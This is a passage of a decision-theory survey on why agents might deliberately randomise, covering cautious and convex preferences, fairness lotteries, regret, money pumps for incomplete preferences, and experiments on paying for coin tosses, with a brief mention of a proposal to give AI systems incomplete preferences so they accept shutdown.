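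| Certainty equivalent | First gamble | Second gamble | Coin toss between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars up to $10 count double | $15 | $16.67 | $15.83 |
| Dollars up to $20 count double | $16.67 | $15 | $15.83 |
| Cautious value (the lower) | $15 | $15 | $15.83 |

The cautious agent who is unsure how to value the money is indifferent between the two gambles, but she values a coin toss between them 83 cents more than either one. Buchak's risk-avoidant agent is also cautious, but she gives extra weight to the worse results and values a toss between two tied gambles less than either one. So whether a cautious person likes or dislikes the toss depends on why she is cautious.

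Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues built their model to explain why people are drawn to certainty. In a version of Allais's problem that they take from Kahneman and Tversky, most people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The model can produce this pattern with only two utility functions. In their example, the 80 per cent gamble is worth about 2,904 under one function, which is less than the sure 3,000. Under the other, the 20 per cent gamble is worth about 535 and the 25 per cent gamble about 530. If the utility set is finite, an agent of this kind strictly wants to randomise between some gambles if and only if she violates expected utility in this direction. Experimenters could therefore test whether the people who like tossing coins between gambles are also the ones who are drawn to certainty.

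Such an agent may have started out with gaps in her ranking. Suppose she has a set of utility functions and can't compare some lotteries with some sure sums, but has to choose anyway. Whenever she is in doubt, she takes the sure sum. The only way to complete her ranking by this rule is the cautious ranking based on the same functions. Her choices are then indistinguishable from those of someone whose ranking never had gaps.

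### Choosing to be random

People who face the same choice several times often choose differently, perhaps because their tastes fluctuate or they make mistakes. Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, proposed that they may instead want to randomize. This is reasonable if their preferences are *convex*, meaning that a mixture of two options is always at least as good as the worse of the two. Convex preferences allow indifference to mixing, as in expected utility theory, but they also allow a mixture to be better than either of two equally good options.

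Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, turn this idea into a general model. Let M be a menu, co(M) the set of all lotteries the agent can make by randomising over M, and ρ(M) the lottery that results from her choice. She has a complete ranking of lotteries, and

ρ(M) ≽ q for every q in co(M).

She picks the best chances she can give herself and doesn't value randomness for its own sake. She also satisfies Stochastic Dominance, as usually defined, for lotteries over money.

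If Nadia owns a coin and will abide by its result, she doesn't need the recruiter to offer L, because she can flip her own coin to choose between the two jobs. Adding L to her options should not change her chances of taking each job, except perhaps when several options tie. So if she leaves the library only when the recruiter offers his coin, either she doesn't trust herself to follow her own or she values something else about his, such as someone else being in charge of it.

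Removing an option can distinguish this model from one of fluctuating tastes. Suppose Nadia scores each plan by its worst result and can choose among both jobs and the library. Her best plan is to toss a coin between the jobs, so she takes the publisher half the time. If the archive withdraws its offer, she can no longer balance the two jobs. Any mixture of the publisher and the library scores less than the library alone, so her chance of taking the publisher falls from a half to zero. If her tastes fluctuated instead, with each function in charge half the time, she would take the publisher half the time in both cases. In general, fluctuating tastes can't make an option less likely to be chosen when another is removed.

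Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also need to exclude people who randomise only because two options tie. Their test reverses sweetening. They make one option slightly worse by mixing in a small chance of the worst possible outcome, then do the same to the other. Someone who was only breaking a tie will stop randomising, while someone with a taste for mixing may continue. For a continuous version of the model, they prove that an agent passes this test for some pair of options exactly when she strictly prefers some mixture to both of its components.

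Like the cautious model, this one forbids mixing two unequal sums of money, since the larger sum dominates every mixture. People don't always comply. According to Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, Rehbeck and Stelnicki found in 2024 that more than 70 per cent of the mixtures people made from two sums gave the smaller sum some chance. Convex preferences of this kind can't explain that. A formula that Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki study might, because it can reward randomising between final outcomes directly. The agent chooses the probabilities p(z) that maximise

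Σ [u(z)p(z) − c(p(z))],

where c is a convex function. If c(p) = p ln p, for instance, two equally good prizes each get a half chance, and a prize that is one point better than the other gets about 73 per cent. Sweetening A therefore shifts the odds she wants instead of ending her wish to randomise. An alternative is that people who mix two sums are confused about the task or simply make mistakes, which the formula can't rule out.

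Adeney suggests a check in which someone chooses her own mixture of A and B, and then mixes again, this time between that mixture and A. If she made the mixture because she liked it best, she should now put all the weight on it. Fewer than 15 per cent of the observations in his experiment fitted this prediction.

### Which choices reveal convex preferences

An agent who strictly prefers L to both A and B clearly has a taste for mixing. Choices are often less direct evidence of that taste, and *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) shows how to test whether a set of choices could come from convex preferences.

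Under convex preferences, every mixture of the items on a menu is at least as good as the worst item. So is anything the agent ranks at least as high as such a mixture. Repeating these two steps gives a growing collection of things that must all be at least as good as the worst item, whichever item that is. Suppose she strictly prefers each item on the menu to at least one thing in the collection. Then no item can be the worst, so her preferences can't be convex.

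For example, if Nadia prefers both the publisher and the archive to the coin, no convex ranking fits her choices. The same is true if she prefers both jobs to the library and finds the library at least as good as the coin. With ten chosen options, a researcher would have to check about a thousand menus in this way, but Quah and Tang's procedure needs at most ten checks because it discards the items that could be the worst at each round.

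They also show that a researcher's other assumptions can change the verdict. Scaled up to prizes of at most $100, their example has these three gambles:

- The first pays a random sum from $0 to $12.50 or from $50 to $87.50.
- The second pays a random sum from the remaining ranges, $12.50 to $50 and $87.50 to $100.
- The third pays a random sum from $0 to $100, but favours sums between $25 and $75.

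Suppose someone chooses each of the first two gambles over the third. These choices are compatible with convex preferences. If her preferences are convex, a coin toss between the first two gambles is at least as good as the worse of them, and so at least as good as the third. But the toss makes every sum from $0 to $100 equally likely, which is a riskier version of the third gamble with the same average. If she always dislikes extra risk, she prefers the third gamble to the toss. So, given her choices, she can't both have convex preferences and always dislike extra risk.

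The test is better at refuting convexity than at revealing a taste for mixing, because people who maximise expected utility also pass it.

### Giving each person a fair chance

Fairness can make a lottery better than its prizes even when everyone is sure how to value them. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used this point against John Harsanyi, who had argued that a society's preferences over lotteries should obey expected utility theory. Suppose a society has one benefit to give out and is indifferent about which of two people receives it.

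| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | First person | First person |
| Fair draw | First person | Second person |

Independence implies that the policies are equally good, for the same reason that tossing the coin was exactly as good as taking the publisher's job when the jobs tied. Diamond thought the fair draw was better because the fixed policy gives the second person no chance.

In Machina's example, a mother would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it to either of her children, Abigail and Benjamin. We can represent her preferences as the product of two expected utilities, a formula that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues mention as an example of convex preferences. Suppose each child's utility is 2 with the treat and 1 without. Giving the treat to either child is then worth 2 × 1 = 2, the toss is worth 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and throwing the treat away is worth 1. The mother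 prefers the toss to either of its prizes even though she has no gaps in her preferences.

The mother tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she agrees and he wins, Abigail can make the same argument, and if the mother keeps agreeing, she will never give either child the treat. She will probably tell Benjamin that he has had his chance.

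One way to defend the mother is to say that the description "Abigail gets the treat" left out how Abigail got it. Abigail getting the treat because she won a fair draw is better than Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. Both prizes of the toss are then better than the outcomes the mother could have chosen directly, so she doesn't violate outcome dominance. Tossing again would have no advantage, since Abigail has already won fairly.

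This seems right as a description of what the mother cares about. But if we may add anything we like to the description of an outcome, we can excuse every violation of Independence. The person in Allais's example could say that getting nothing is worse when she gave up a certain £1,000 to gamble. Broome answers that we should distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, and fairness seems to pass that test. A technical difficulty remains, because Independence applies to lotteries over any outcomes, including one that gives "Abigail wins a fair draw" for certain, and a draw that Abigail is certain to win isn't fair.

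Elster's *Taming Chance* (1987) gives a very different case in which uncertainty changes what an outcome is like. He would prefer a shorter life expectancy with an uncertain date of death to a longer life with a known one. He thinks that knowing the date would be intolerable and might take the meaning out of all the days before it, so his preference doesn't depend on the chance of living longer.

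A mother who cares about fairness will act differently from one who can't compare the two outcomes. She will give up something to have the toss, such as a small part of the treat. Suppose Abigail likes this treat slightly more. If a toss is impossible, the mother who cares about fairness will give it to Abigail, whereas the one who can't compare the outcomes might still be unable to choose. If a toss is possible, the mother who cares about fairness may still want one.

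The odds she wants depend on the children's claims. If the claims are equal, she will probably insist on even odds, although the formula above would give Abigail about a 55 per cent chance if her utility with the treat were 2.1 instead of 2. Unequal claims can justify unequal odds. Elster describes Georgia's land lottery of 1832, in which orphans, veterans of the Revolutionary War and heads of families had two chances and other citizens had one.

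An agent who values fairness should also care how the draw works. Elster argues that a draw is fair only if people believe the device is unbiased, and that an event nobody can predict or control works as well as a coin. He retells the story of Darius, who agreed with his rivals that the empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first. Darius had his horse brought to the meeting place beforehand with a mare, so that it would neigh there. An agent who only wants to balance one utility function against another has no reason to object to a rigged draw if she still faces the right odds. Fairness also gives Nadia little reason to toss a coin between her jobs, unless she thinks both employers have a claim on her.

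### Avoiding regret and blame

Nadia might want the coin for the reason Shao gives, which is that she would blame herself less for how the job turns out. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a similar model by Dwenger and co-authors.

Suppose each job is worth 500 points to Nadia before counting regret. She expects to lose four points to regret if she chooses a job herself, but only one if a coin toss determines which one she takes. Staying at the library is worth 498, and she won't regret it.

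| | Without a bonus | With a one-point bonus for the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the publisher | 496 | 497 |
| Choosing the archive | 496 | 496 |
| Staying at the library | 498 | 498 |
| Tossing the coin | 499 | 499.5 |

She refuses each job but accepts a coin flip between them, and adding a small bonus to the publisher job doesn't change either answer. A tester who saw only this would probably conclude that she can't compare the jobs with the library. The tester could learn more by removing the library and the coin flip and asking her to choose between the archive and the publisher with the bonus. She will choose the publisher, even if she dislikes having to choose. If she had a gap between the jobs, she might have no preference between them even with the bonus.

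Nadia will give up as much as one point to toss the coin instead of staying at the library, but this is less helpful here because an agent with a gap may also give up points for a coin that beats the library on every function. A better test is how much she would give up to replace the publisher with the coin. If she has regret and there is no bonus, she would give up as much as three points, whereas she would give up nothing if she has a gap.

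If a biased coin relieves her of as much regret as a fair one, she will prefer a coin that almost always sends her to the improved publisher. A coin with 99 to 1 odds is worth 499.99 points to her, compared with 499.5 for the fair coin. The same odds wouldn't move the Nadia with two utility functions, because that lottery scores only 1.09 on the second function and the library scores 5. Someone who sees a 99 to 1 coin as little different from choosing for herself will get less relief from it, and may prefer odds between even and 99 to 1.

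Replacing the coin with a person would also help. If Nadia only wants to avoid the decision, she should be happy for the recruiter to choose for her, even if she has no idea which job he will pick. That wouldn't satisfy someone who needs particular odds, or a parent who wants a fair draw.

But responsibility can also put people off using a coin. Elster thinks that people dislike uncertainty partly because it prevents them from making choices they can justify to themselves and others. Tossing a coin requires them to admit they have run out of reasons, which they are reluctant to do: "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason." Nadia might blame herself less if the coin sent her to the archive, but she would still have to tell her parents that she had turned down a job in their city because of a coin toss. If she expects to have to explain herself, she may refuse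 the coin even though she can't choose between the jobs.

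## Whether a coin's verdict holds over a series of choices

Suppose Nadia accepts the recruiter's coin, it lands heads, and she starts at the publisher. Before the toss, the coin scored 5.5 on both of her utility functions and the library scored 5. Her job now scores 10 on one function and 1 on the other, and she can't compare it with the library or the archive. If either is still open to her, she again can't choose between it and the publisher.

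Nadia might toss another coin if the library offers to take her back on worse terms, which score 4 on both functions. She can't compare those terms with the publisher, and she couldn't have compared them with the archive if the first coin had landed tails. If she tosses a coin whenever she can't compare two options, she has an even chance of going back. Accepting the recruiter's proposal then scores ½ × 5.5 + ½ × 4 = 4.75 on both functions, which is less than the 5 she started with. So if she knows she has this habit, she should turn the recruiter down unless something will stop her from tossing again.

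The coin's verdict would hold if something bound her to it. The recruiter could have her sign a two-year contract before he tosses the coin, or the library could fill her post. But a contract also keeps her from taking a later offer that she would prefer.

She could instead resolve to abide by the coin, or she could follow Bewley's rule of inertia, with the new job as her status quo. Under that rule, her position can never get worse on either function, because she swaps only if neither function ranks the new option lower. But she may miss some improvements.

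### Danan's money pump

Danan (2010) showed in *Randomization vs. Selection* that routinely randomising between incomparable options can lead to a *money pump*, a chain of decisions that leaves the agent with less money and nothing in return. Two offers are enough to create one for Nadia. She works at the publisher, and the recruiter offers her the job at the archive. If she moves, he then offers her old job back at a lower salary. The lower-paid job scores 9 and 0 on her two functions, one point less on each than the job she had. The archive job scores 1 and 10, so she can't compare it with either version of the publisher's job, and she tosses a coin each time.

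| First toss | Second toss | Where she ends up | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | No second offer | Publisher | ½ |
| Move | Stay | Archive | ¼ |
| Move | Move back | Publisher, lower salary | ¼ |

In the last row, she is back in her old job with lower pay. A single lottery with three-to-one odds in favour of the publisher would have given her the same chances of working at each place without risking the pay cut. That lottery scores 7.75 and 3.25 on her two functions, while the two tosses score 7.5 and 3.

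The recruiter can make the loss almost certain by repeating each offer until she accepts. If he makes each offer up to ten times, the chance that she makes both moves is (1 − 1/1,024)², or about 99.8 per cent. He can then start another round with slightly lower pay at both employers.

Danan also showed that the agent can avoid these losses by deliberately selecting one of the incomparable options instead of randomising. Nadia can still lose this way if she selects the archive in March for the sake of the work and the lower-paid publisher in June for the sake of her parents, but she can prevent this by using the same weighting each time. If she gives 60 per cent of the weight to the first function, the publisher is worth 6.4, the archive 4.6 and the lower-paid publisher 5.4, so she never leaves the publisher. If she gives it 40 per cent, they are worth 4.6, 6.4 and 3.6, so she moves to the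 archive and stays there. No fixed weighting will lead her from the publisher to the archive and then to the lower-paid publisher, because every weighting puts the lower-paid job one point below the original. Separate coin tosses don't rule out that sequence, because the second toss doesn't depend on the first.

Randomising between options that are exactly equal is different. Danan found that it costs nothing compared with deliberate selection. If both jobs are worth 500 points to Nadia and the pay cut would bring the publisher down to 499, she may toss a coin over the first offer, but she will refuse the second without one. However many times she tosses, she only exchanges one job worth 500 points for another. (Tied gambles can be an exception, as they were for Reu.)

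### Is the loss a sign of irrationality?

In *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, Yan argues that an agent who pumps money out of herself in this way need not be less rational than one who doesn't. In Yan's main example, the agent chooses between A and B, and can then keep what she chose or trade it for a slightly worse version of the other. If she tosses a coin both times, she has a half chance of ending up with one of the worse versions. She would never take a worse version if all four options were on one menu, but neither of her actual choices was between a better option and a worse one.

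We might want to say that the second choice was a mistake because of what she had passed up earlier. Yan's argument against this compares two histories:

1. Nadia turned down the publisher at a high salary and took the archive. She can now swap the archive for the publisher at an ordinary salary. If she does, she ends up with less than she could have had, so it seems she should stay at the archive.
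2. Nadia turned down the archive at a high salary and took the publisher at an ordinary one. She can now swap the publisher for the archive at an ordinary salary. By the same reasoning, it seems she should stay at the publisher.

In both cases, Nadia chooses between the same two jobs at the same salaries. If only the available options matter, she can't have more reason to choose the archive in one case and the publisher in the other. Yan thinks that giving weight to the lost offer is a form of the sunk cost fallacy, like finishing a canal just because half of it is already dug. Nadia may use her history to settle a choice that nothing else settles, but rationality doesn't require her to.

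Yan also compares Nadia at two times to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can both act rationally and still reach a result that is worse for both. The comparison is not very close, because each player in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting, whatever the other does, while Nadia's later self gains nothing by switching. Her later self also wants the same things as her earlier self and knows what her earlier self did.

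Even if Yan is right that the second toss is not itself a mistake, the argument doesn't justify a policy of tossing. If Nadia decides in January to toss a coin whenever she is stuck, she is making a single choice among policies. Given the recruiter's two upcoming offers, one toss at three-to-one odds does better than that policy on both functions. Yan accepts that it is less rational to choose an option you know is worse than another on the same menu.

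Yan's argument assumes that the agent can't bind herself by resolve, but others have tried to explain how she could. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, considers agents who depart from expected utility theory and interprets resolve as cooperation between a person's successive selves. He proposes ways to implement it that prevent money pumps and can be computed in a reasonable time. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, thinks that spelling out the resolute approach in detail makes its problems apparent.

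When the recruiter offers to bring Nadia back to the publisher at a lower salary, she doesn't prefer that job to the archive. She can therefore keep a resolution to stay without acting against her present preferences, so the common worry that resolve can require this doesn't apply to her.

### An agreement that fills the gap

Nadia could also avoid Danan's money pump by keeping what she has whenever she can't compare it with the alternative. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023) argues that this policy has a drawback too, and that she could do better by using chance to settle those comparisons in advance.

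In one example, John and David are sharing a pizza, and someone offers them a series of chances to swap it for one with a different topping. They swap only if both prefer the new topping, so each has a veto.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

We can treat the pair as one agent with two utility functions. This agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but can't compare anchovy with either. It won't swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, and it won't swap anchovy for pepperoni, because David objects. So it may be left with mushroom when it could have swapped mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

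Wentworth and Lorell suggest that John give up his veto on the first of these swaps and David give up his on the second. The pair would then rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, with no gap. But David might lose out if they get many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than mushroom for anchovy. So John and David let a random draw decide, as soon as they sign the agreement, whether each of them gives up his veto. They set the odds so that their overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same.

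Wentworth and Lorell give no figures for the odds, but we can work them out for a simple case. Suppose the pair start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The chances of each final topping, out of 1,000, are:

| Final topping | Both keep their vetoes | Both give them up | John gives his up, David does so with probability 7/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 8 | 8 | 8 |
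| Mushroom | 104 | 56 | 56 |
| Anchovy | 168 | 152 | 168 |
| Pepperoni | 232 | 296 | 280 |
| Sausage | 488 | 488 | 488 |

The random agreement replaces 48 chances of mushroom with 48 chances of pepperoni and changes nothing else. Each of them gains 0.048 points on average.

With these utilities, both would also gain by giving up their vetoes outright. But if David valued pepperoni at 1.2 instead of 2, so that he barely preferred it to mushroom, he would lose about 0.02 points by the outright agreement, because he would get less anchovy. The random agreement would still benefit him a little. It benefits both of them as long as both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, no matter how strongly they feel about anchovy.

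Wentworth and Lorell think the argument applies whenever an agent prefers one thing to another and can't compare a third with either, which is the pattern that sweetening reveals. They conclude that such an agent has a reason to commit itself to more complete preferences, until a single utility function describes them.

The paper acknowledges some gaps in the argument. John and David ignore future offers when they decide whether to swap, but consider them when they sign the agreement. This is odd in a person, though a designer, for example, might set an agent's preferences beforehand. And if John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no odds that both find attractive.

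### Looking ahead without filling the gap

Wentworth and Lorell were responding partly to Elliott Thornley, who had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would be willing to shut down. If such systems tended to fill the gaps in their preferences, the proposal might fail.

Thornley replied that the argument works only against a short-sighted rule under which the agent refuses any swap that lowers its score on some function, without considering what the swap might lead to. He recommends the *Caprice Rule* instead. Under this rule, the agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every function and better on at least one, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy now and then for pepperoni. The rule forbids keeping the mushroom, since both prefer pepperoni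 to mushroom. So they accept the anchovy, and may then keep it or swap it for pepperoni. The agreement would not improve on this, and they still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

Often David and John won't know which offers are coming. They can then treat the anchovy as a lottery between anchovy and pepperoni. If there is an even chance of a pepperoni offer and they would accept it, the lottery is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John, compared with 1 and 2 for mushroom, so they prefer to swap. If they would instead toss a coin over the pepperoni, their chance of getting it would be only a quarter. The lottery would then be worth 1.5 to John, and they could not compare it with mushroom. So whether the first swap is worth making can depend on whether they have already decided how to respond to the second offer.

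When a pepperoni offer is less likely, as with three random offers, this reasoning doesn't rule out keeping the mushroom. But John and David can also compare whole plans before any offers arrive, and at that point keeping both vetoes is worse for each of them than giving both up.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns the idea of comparing plans into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) for agents whose preferences may be neither complete nor transitive. Under Bradley's rule, the agent eliminates any option if she prefers another one to it. She then eliminates anything she considers exactly as good as an eliminated option.

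Petersen's rule applies this to plans and adds a way of choosing among those that remain. The agent drops any plan that, at an earlier point, was worse than another acceptable plan. Suppose Nadia is at the archive and can return to the publisher at a lower salary. Staying and returning are both acceptable by her present preferences, but leaving and returning on less pay was always worse than never leaving, so she stays. The rule uses her history only when her preferences don't settle the choice. Yan would permit Nadia to choose this way but would not require it.

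Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule never carry out a plan when a better one was available, and considers three ways in which they might deal with the future:

- A *naive* agent picks an acceptable plan at each step and may reconsider it at the next. The result holds for her if the chance of an event never depends on what she plans to do after it.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts her own later choices and works backwards from them. The result holds for her even without that condition, but it can fail if she uses Bradley's rule on its own.
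- A *resolute* agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it. She avoids inferior plans by construction.

So an agent doesn't have to fill the gaps in her preferences to avoid inferior plans. Petersen argues that following the rule doesn't gradually fill them either. He gives the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but this doesn't mean that it prefers hay to water, since either plan was acceptable when it set off.

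In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reader objects that this just moves the completion of preferences to the start. The objection has some force, because while the mule is carrying out its plan, it behaves as if it preferred hay. But if it faces an unrelated choice between hay and water the next morning, it may choose the water, whereas a mule that had come to prefer hay would choose the hay again. Petersen also considers agents who face choices they had never thought of. Following the rule completes their preferences further only if new options appear, and even then the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far completion can go.

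### One toss or many

Danan warns against randomising between incomparable options, while Wentworth and Lorell recommend a random agreement. We can compare the two approaches using the pizza example. Suppose John and David make no agreement, but toss a fair coin whenever one of them wants to swap and the other doesn't. With the same three offers, they have a 108 in 1,000 chance of ending up with mushroom and a 228 in 1,000 chance of pepperoni. The other chances are the same as when both keep their vetoes. Compared with keeping both vetoes, tossing each time shifts four chances in 1,000 from pepperoni to mushroom, while the agreement shifts 48 from mushroom to pepperoni.

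Under the agreement, chance decides before the first offer whether David keeps his veto, and he keeps to the result throughout the series. With the habit, each toss can reverse the result of an earlier one, so the pair may go from pepperoni to anchovy and then to mushroom, which they both like less than pepperoni. Thornley and Petersen can also allow a coin toss, provided it selects one of the acceptable plans and the agent's later choices don't turn that plan into a worse one.

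## Experiments in which people choose or pay to randomise

Experimenters have offered many people a choice like Nadia's, usually with small sums of money instead of jobs. Accepting a free coin toss shows little by itself, because someone who is exactly indifferent between A and B may accept it too. Experimenters can learn more from the range over which she wants to randomise. If a gamble is worth exactly $8 to her, she should prefer it to $7 and prefer $9 to it, so $8 is the only amount at which a toss is as good as choosing. They can also learn from whether she would pay for the toss, since an indifferent person would not.

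These predictions are firmest when A and B are certain outcomes, because the predictions then follow from outcome dominance alone. Most experiments have used gambles instead, and some agents like to mix gambles even though their preferences have no gaps.

### The same question three times in a row

People who answer a repeated question differently may have forgotten their first answer, or their tastes may have changed. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) made these explanations less likely by asking some questions three times in a row. Participants chose between gambles and knew the question would be repeated. If chance decides which of the three answers counts, someone who names A twice and B once has given herself a two-in-three chance of A.

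Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, an overview of such experiments, that 71 per cent of participants gave different answers when they knew they were being asked the same question again. Adeney gives a figure of 90 per cent for repetitions that were further apart. People who varied their answers in one condition also tended to do so in the other. They thought for a long time about the first of the three questions and hardly at all about the next two, as if carrying out a plan. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked them afterwards why they had varied their answers, most said roughly that they weren't sure what to choose.

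Forgetting can't explain this, and changing tastes could explain it only if they changed within seconds. Indifference is harder to rule out, because participants paid nothing to vary their answers. They varied them almost only when neither gamble was clearly better, which is also when one would expect indifference. But the questions in which they randomised were not simply those in which the two gambles had the closest expected utilities.

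The same experiment offered a coin toss for a fee, and 29 per cent of participants paid for it. An indifferent person has no reason to pay. Nor does someone who only wants particular odds, if she trusts herself to follow a coin she tosses in her head. Some of those who paid may therefore have wanted to avoid making the decision themselves. In a separate experiment by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, the toss was free and 53 per cent took it.

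How the experimenter describes the lottery seems to strongly affect how often people choose it. Permana labelled the random draw "I am not sure what to choose", and participants picked it less than 10 per cent of the time. People may be more willing to toss a coin than to admit they are unsure.

Agranov, Healy and Nielsen asked each question 20 times and paid for one randomly chosen answer. According to Adeney, 17 per cent of their participants never mixed their answers and 52 per cent always did. Some people mixed even when one option gave better chances than the other, which is a mistake on most theories. In another version, participants learned after each answer whether it was the one that counted. They then mixed considerably less in the questions with a better option, but not in the others. So confusion about the task probably explains some of the mixing between unequal options, but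 it explains the rest poorly.

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the original result with repeated pairs of gambles. People's randomising was related to conflicts between conspicuous features of the gambles, such as the chances of extreme results. Neither the difficulty of the task nor the mental load on participants explained the randomising.

### How wide the range is

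In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva measured the range directly. They gave people lists of choices in which one option stayed the same and the other improved from row to row. In each row, participants could take either option or set their own odds between them. In one list, the fixed option was an even chance of $20 or nothing, and the alternative was a sure sum. On average, people wanted to randomise for every sum between $5.30 and $12. More than three quarters of the participants had such a range in their answers.

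Indifference can't produce a range nearly $7 wide, unless people don't care whether they get $6 or $11. A utility set can produce one, because someone with these bounds may have one function that values the gamble at $5.30 and another that values it at $12. She would then be unable to compare the gamble with any sum in between. The upper bound is surprising because the gamble pays only $10 on average, so the second function would have to favour risk. Most participants' ranges extended above the average payout.

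The range also counts against the cautious model, in which an agent values each gamble at the lowest certainty equivalent that any of her utility functions gives it. Such an agent never strictly prefers a mixture of a gamble and a sure sum to both of them. Suppose the gamble's lowest certainty equivalent is $6 and the sure sum is $8. The function that gives $6 values any mixture of the two at less than $8, so the mixture's cautious value is also below $8 and she should take the sure sum. If the sure sum is $5, the same function values any mixture at less than $6, so she should take the gamble.

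Feldman and Rehbeck also let people set their own odds between gambles. To encourage careful thought, they had participants check their answers. Ninety-five per cent of participants randomised at least once, and about 45 per cent of all choices were mixtures. Careless first answers are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

People may not treat losses in the same way. Agranov and Ortoleva mention early results in their overview in which people who liked to randomise over gains disliked doing so over losses. If these results hold up, a general liking for coin tosses can't explain their behaviour, and a theory based on gaps would need to explain why people respond to gaps differently when they stand to lose.

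### When choosing costs money

A person who cannot choose between two options can pick one at random in her head, and the experimenter will record an ordinary choice. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, gave people a reason to reveal that they were stuck. Their 175 participants, all students at a university in Dalian, China, could pay 0.10 yuan (less than two US cents) to get the option they named, or let a computer pick one of the two at random for free. The computer also drew one choice from the whole experiment to be paid out for real.

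The participants compared each of two gambles with a series of sure sums. The safer gamble offered a 70 per cent chance of winning 24 yuan, and the riskier one a 25 per cent chance of winning 80 yuan. In two further tasks, the participants compared each gamble with varying chances of winning 100 yuan.

| Task | Randomised at least twice, out of 175 | Mean range |
|---|---|---|
| Safer gamble against sure sums | 47 | 1.35 yuan |
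| Riskier gamble against sure sums | 84 | 4.74 yuan |
| Either gamble against sure sums | 96 | |
| Any of the four tasks | 113 | |

Because of the fee, even someone without gaps should sometimes let the computer pick. Suppose she values the safer gamble at 15 yuan and the sure sum is 15.10. Getting the better option instead of a toss is worth only 0.05 yuan to her, which is less than the fee. Paying makes sense only once the better option is worth 0.20 yuan more than the other. If she values small sums in proportion to their amount, she should therefore let the computer pick over a range of sure sums 0.40 yuan wide. Both mean ranges are wider than this, and the one for the riskier gamble is almost twelve times as wide.

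The ranges also correlated weakly (about 0.3) with how sure people said they were in separate choices without the random option. This is some evidence that people weren't just avoiding the fee.

Since randomising was free here, the experiment doesn't show that anyone preferred the lottery to both of its prizes. Someone who can't compare the gamble with 15 yuan has no reason to pay for either, and would let the computer pick even if she had no taste for randomising. Gaps in preferences therefore explain this result more easily than they explain why people pay for a coin toss.

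But gaps don't explain everything the participants did. Shi and colleagues also asked them to choose directly between the two gambles nine times, and about half (88 people) varied their choice. If gaps were the reason, the ranges for the two gambles should have overlapped, so that neither was clearly worth more, but 60 of the 88 had no such overlap. Also, 49 of the 96 people with a range in the sure-sum tasks gave at least one of the gambles an exact value outside its range when they had no random option.

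The experiment was about *preference reversals*, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher value on the one she turned down. In it, 43 per cent of participants chose the safer gamble but valued the riskier one at least as highly, while only 5 per cent did the opposite. Shi and colleagues simulated the experiment a million times to see whether people who were unsure of their values and chose at random would produce this pattern. They came close to reproducing it only by assuming that people use different random processes for choosing and for stating a value. They conclude that people do randomise knowingly, but that the way the experimenter asks also affects what they prefer.

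The ranges differ widely between experiments. Agranov and Ortoleva's range, from $5.30 to $12, is about two thirds of the gamble's average payout, while the mean ranges in Dalian were about 8 per cent and 24 per cent. This may be because Agranov and Ortoleva's participants could set any odds they liked. A person who leans towards the sure sum may want a 90 per cent chance of it and still refuse an even toss. If so, fewer people will want to randomise when offered a fair coin than when they can choose the odds.

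### Mixing a second time

Adeney tested for a taste for mixing by checking whether people keep a mixture they have made. He recruited 900 people online and paid each $5.50, with a one in five chance of a bonus that depended on one of their answers. They faced 12 pairs of gambles, each worth about $12 or $14 on average. In the second part, they chose between a mixture they had made and one of the two gambles in it.

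One group of 300 set their odds with a slider. Another group chose between the two gambles ten times, and Adeney used the proportion of times they chose each gamble as their odds. The remaining 300 also used the slider, but knew that their own mixtures would reappear in the second part.

He compared a taste for mixing with *noisy choice*, the hypothesis that people prefer one gamble but sometimes choose the other by mistake. Suppose someone puts 70 per cent of the weight on the first gamble. If she does so because she prefers it, she should also prefer it to the mixture, which contains some of the worse gamble. So when she divides the weight between the first gamble and the mixture, she should again put more than half on the first gamble.

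| | Fits a taste for mixing | Fits noisy choice |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 14.8% | 75.7% |
| Slider, with a warning that mixtures will return | 23.7% | 75.7% |
| Ten choices | 11.4% | 78.4% |
| Answers at random | 18.2% | 59.6% |

Some answers fit both explanations. Adeney concludes that noise is the main reason for mixing. If he is right, someone who chooses A seven times out of ten should get A, because she doesn't want a 70 per cent chance of it.

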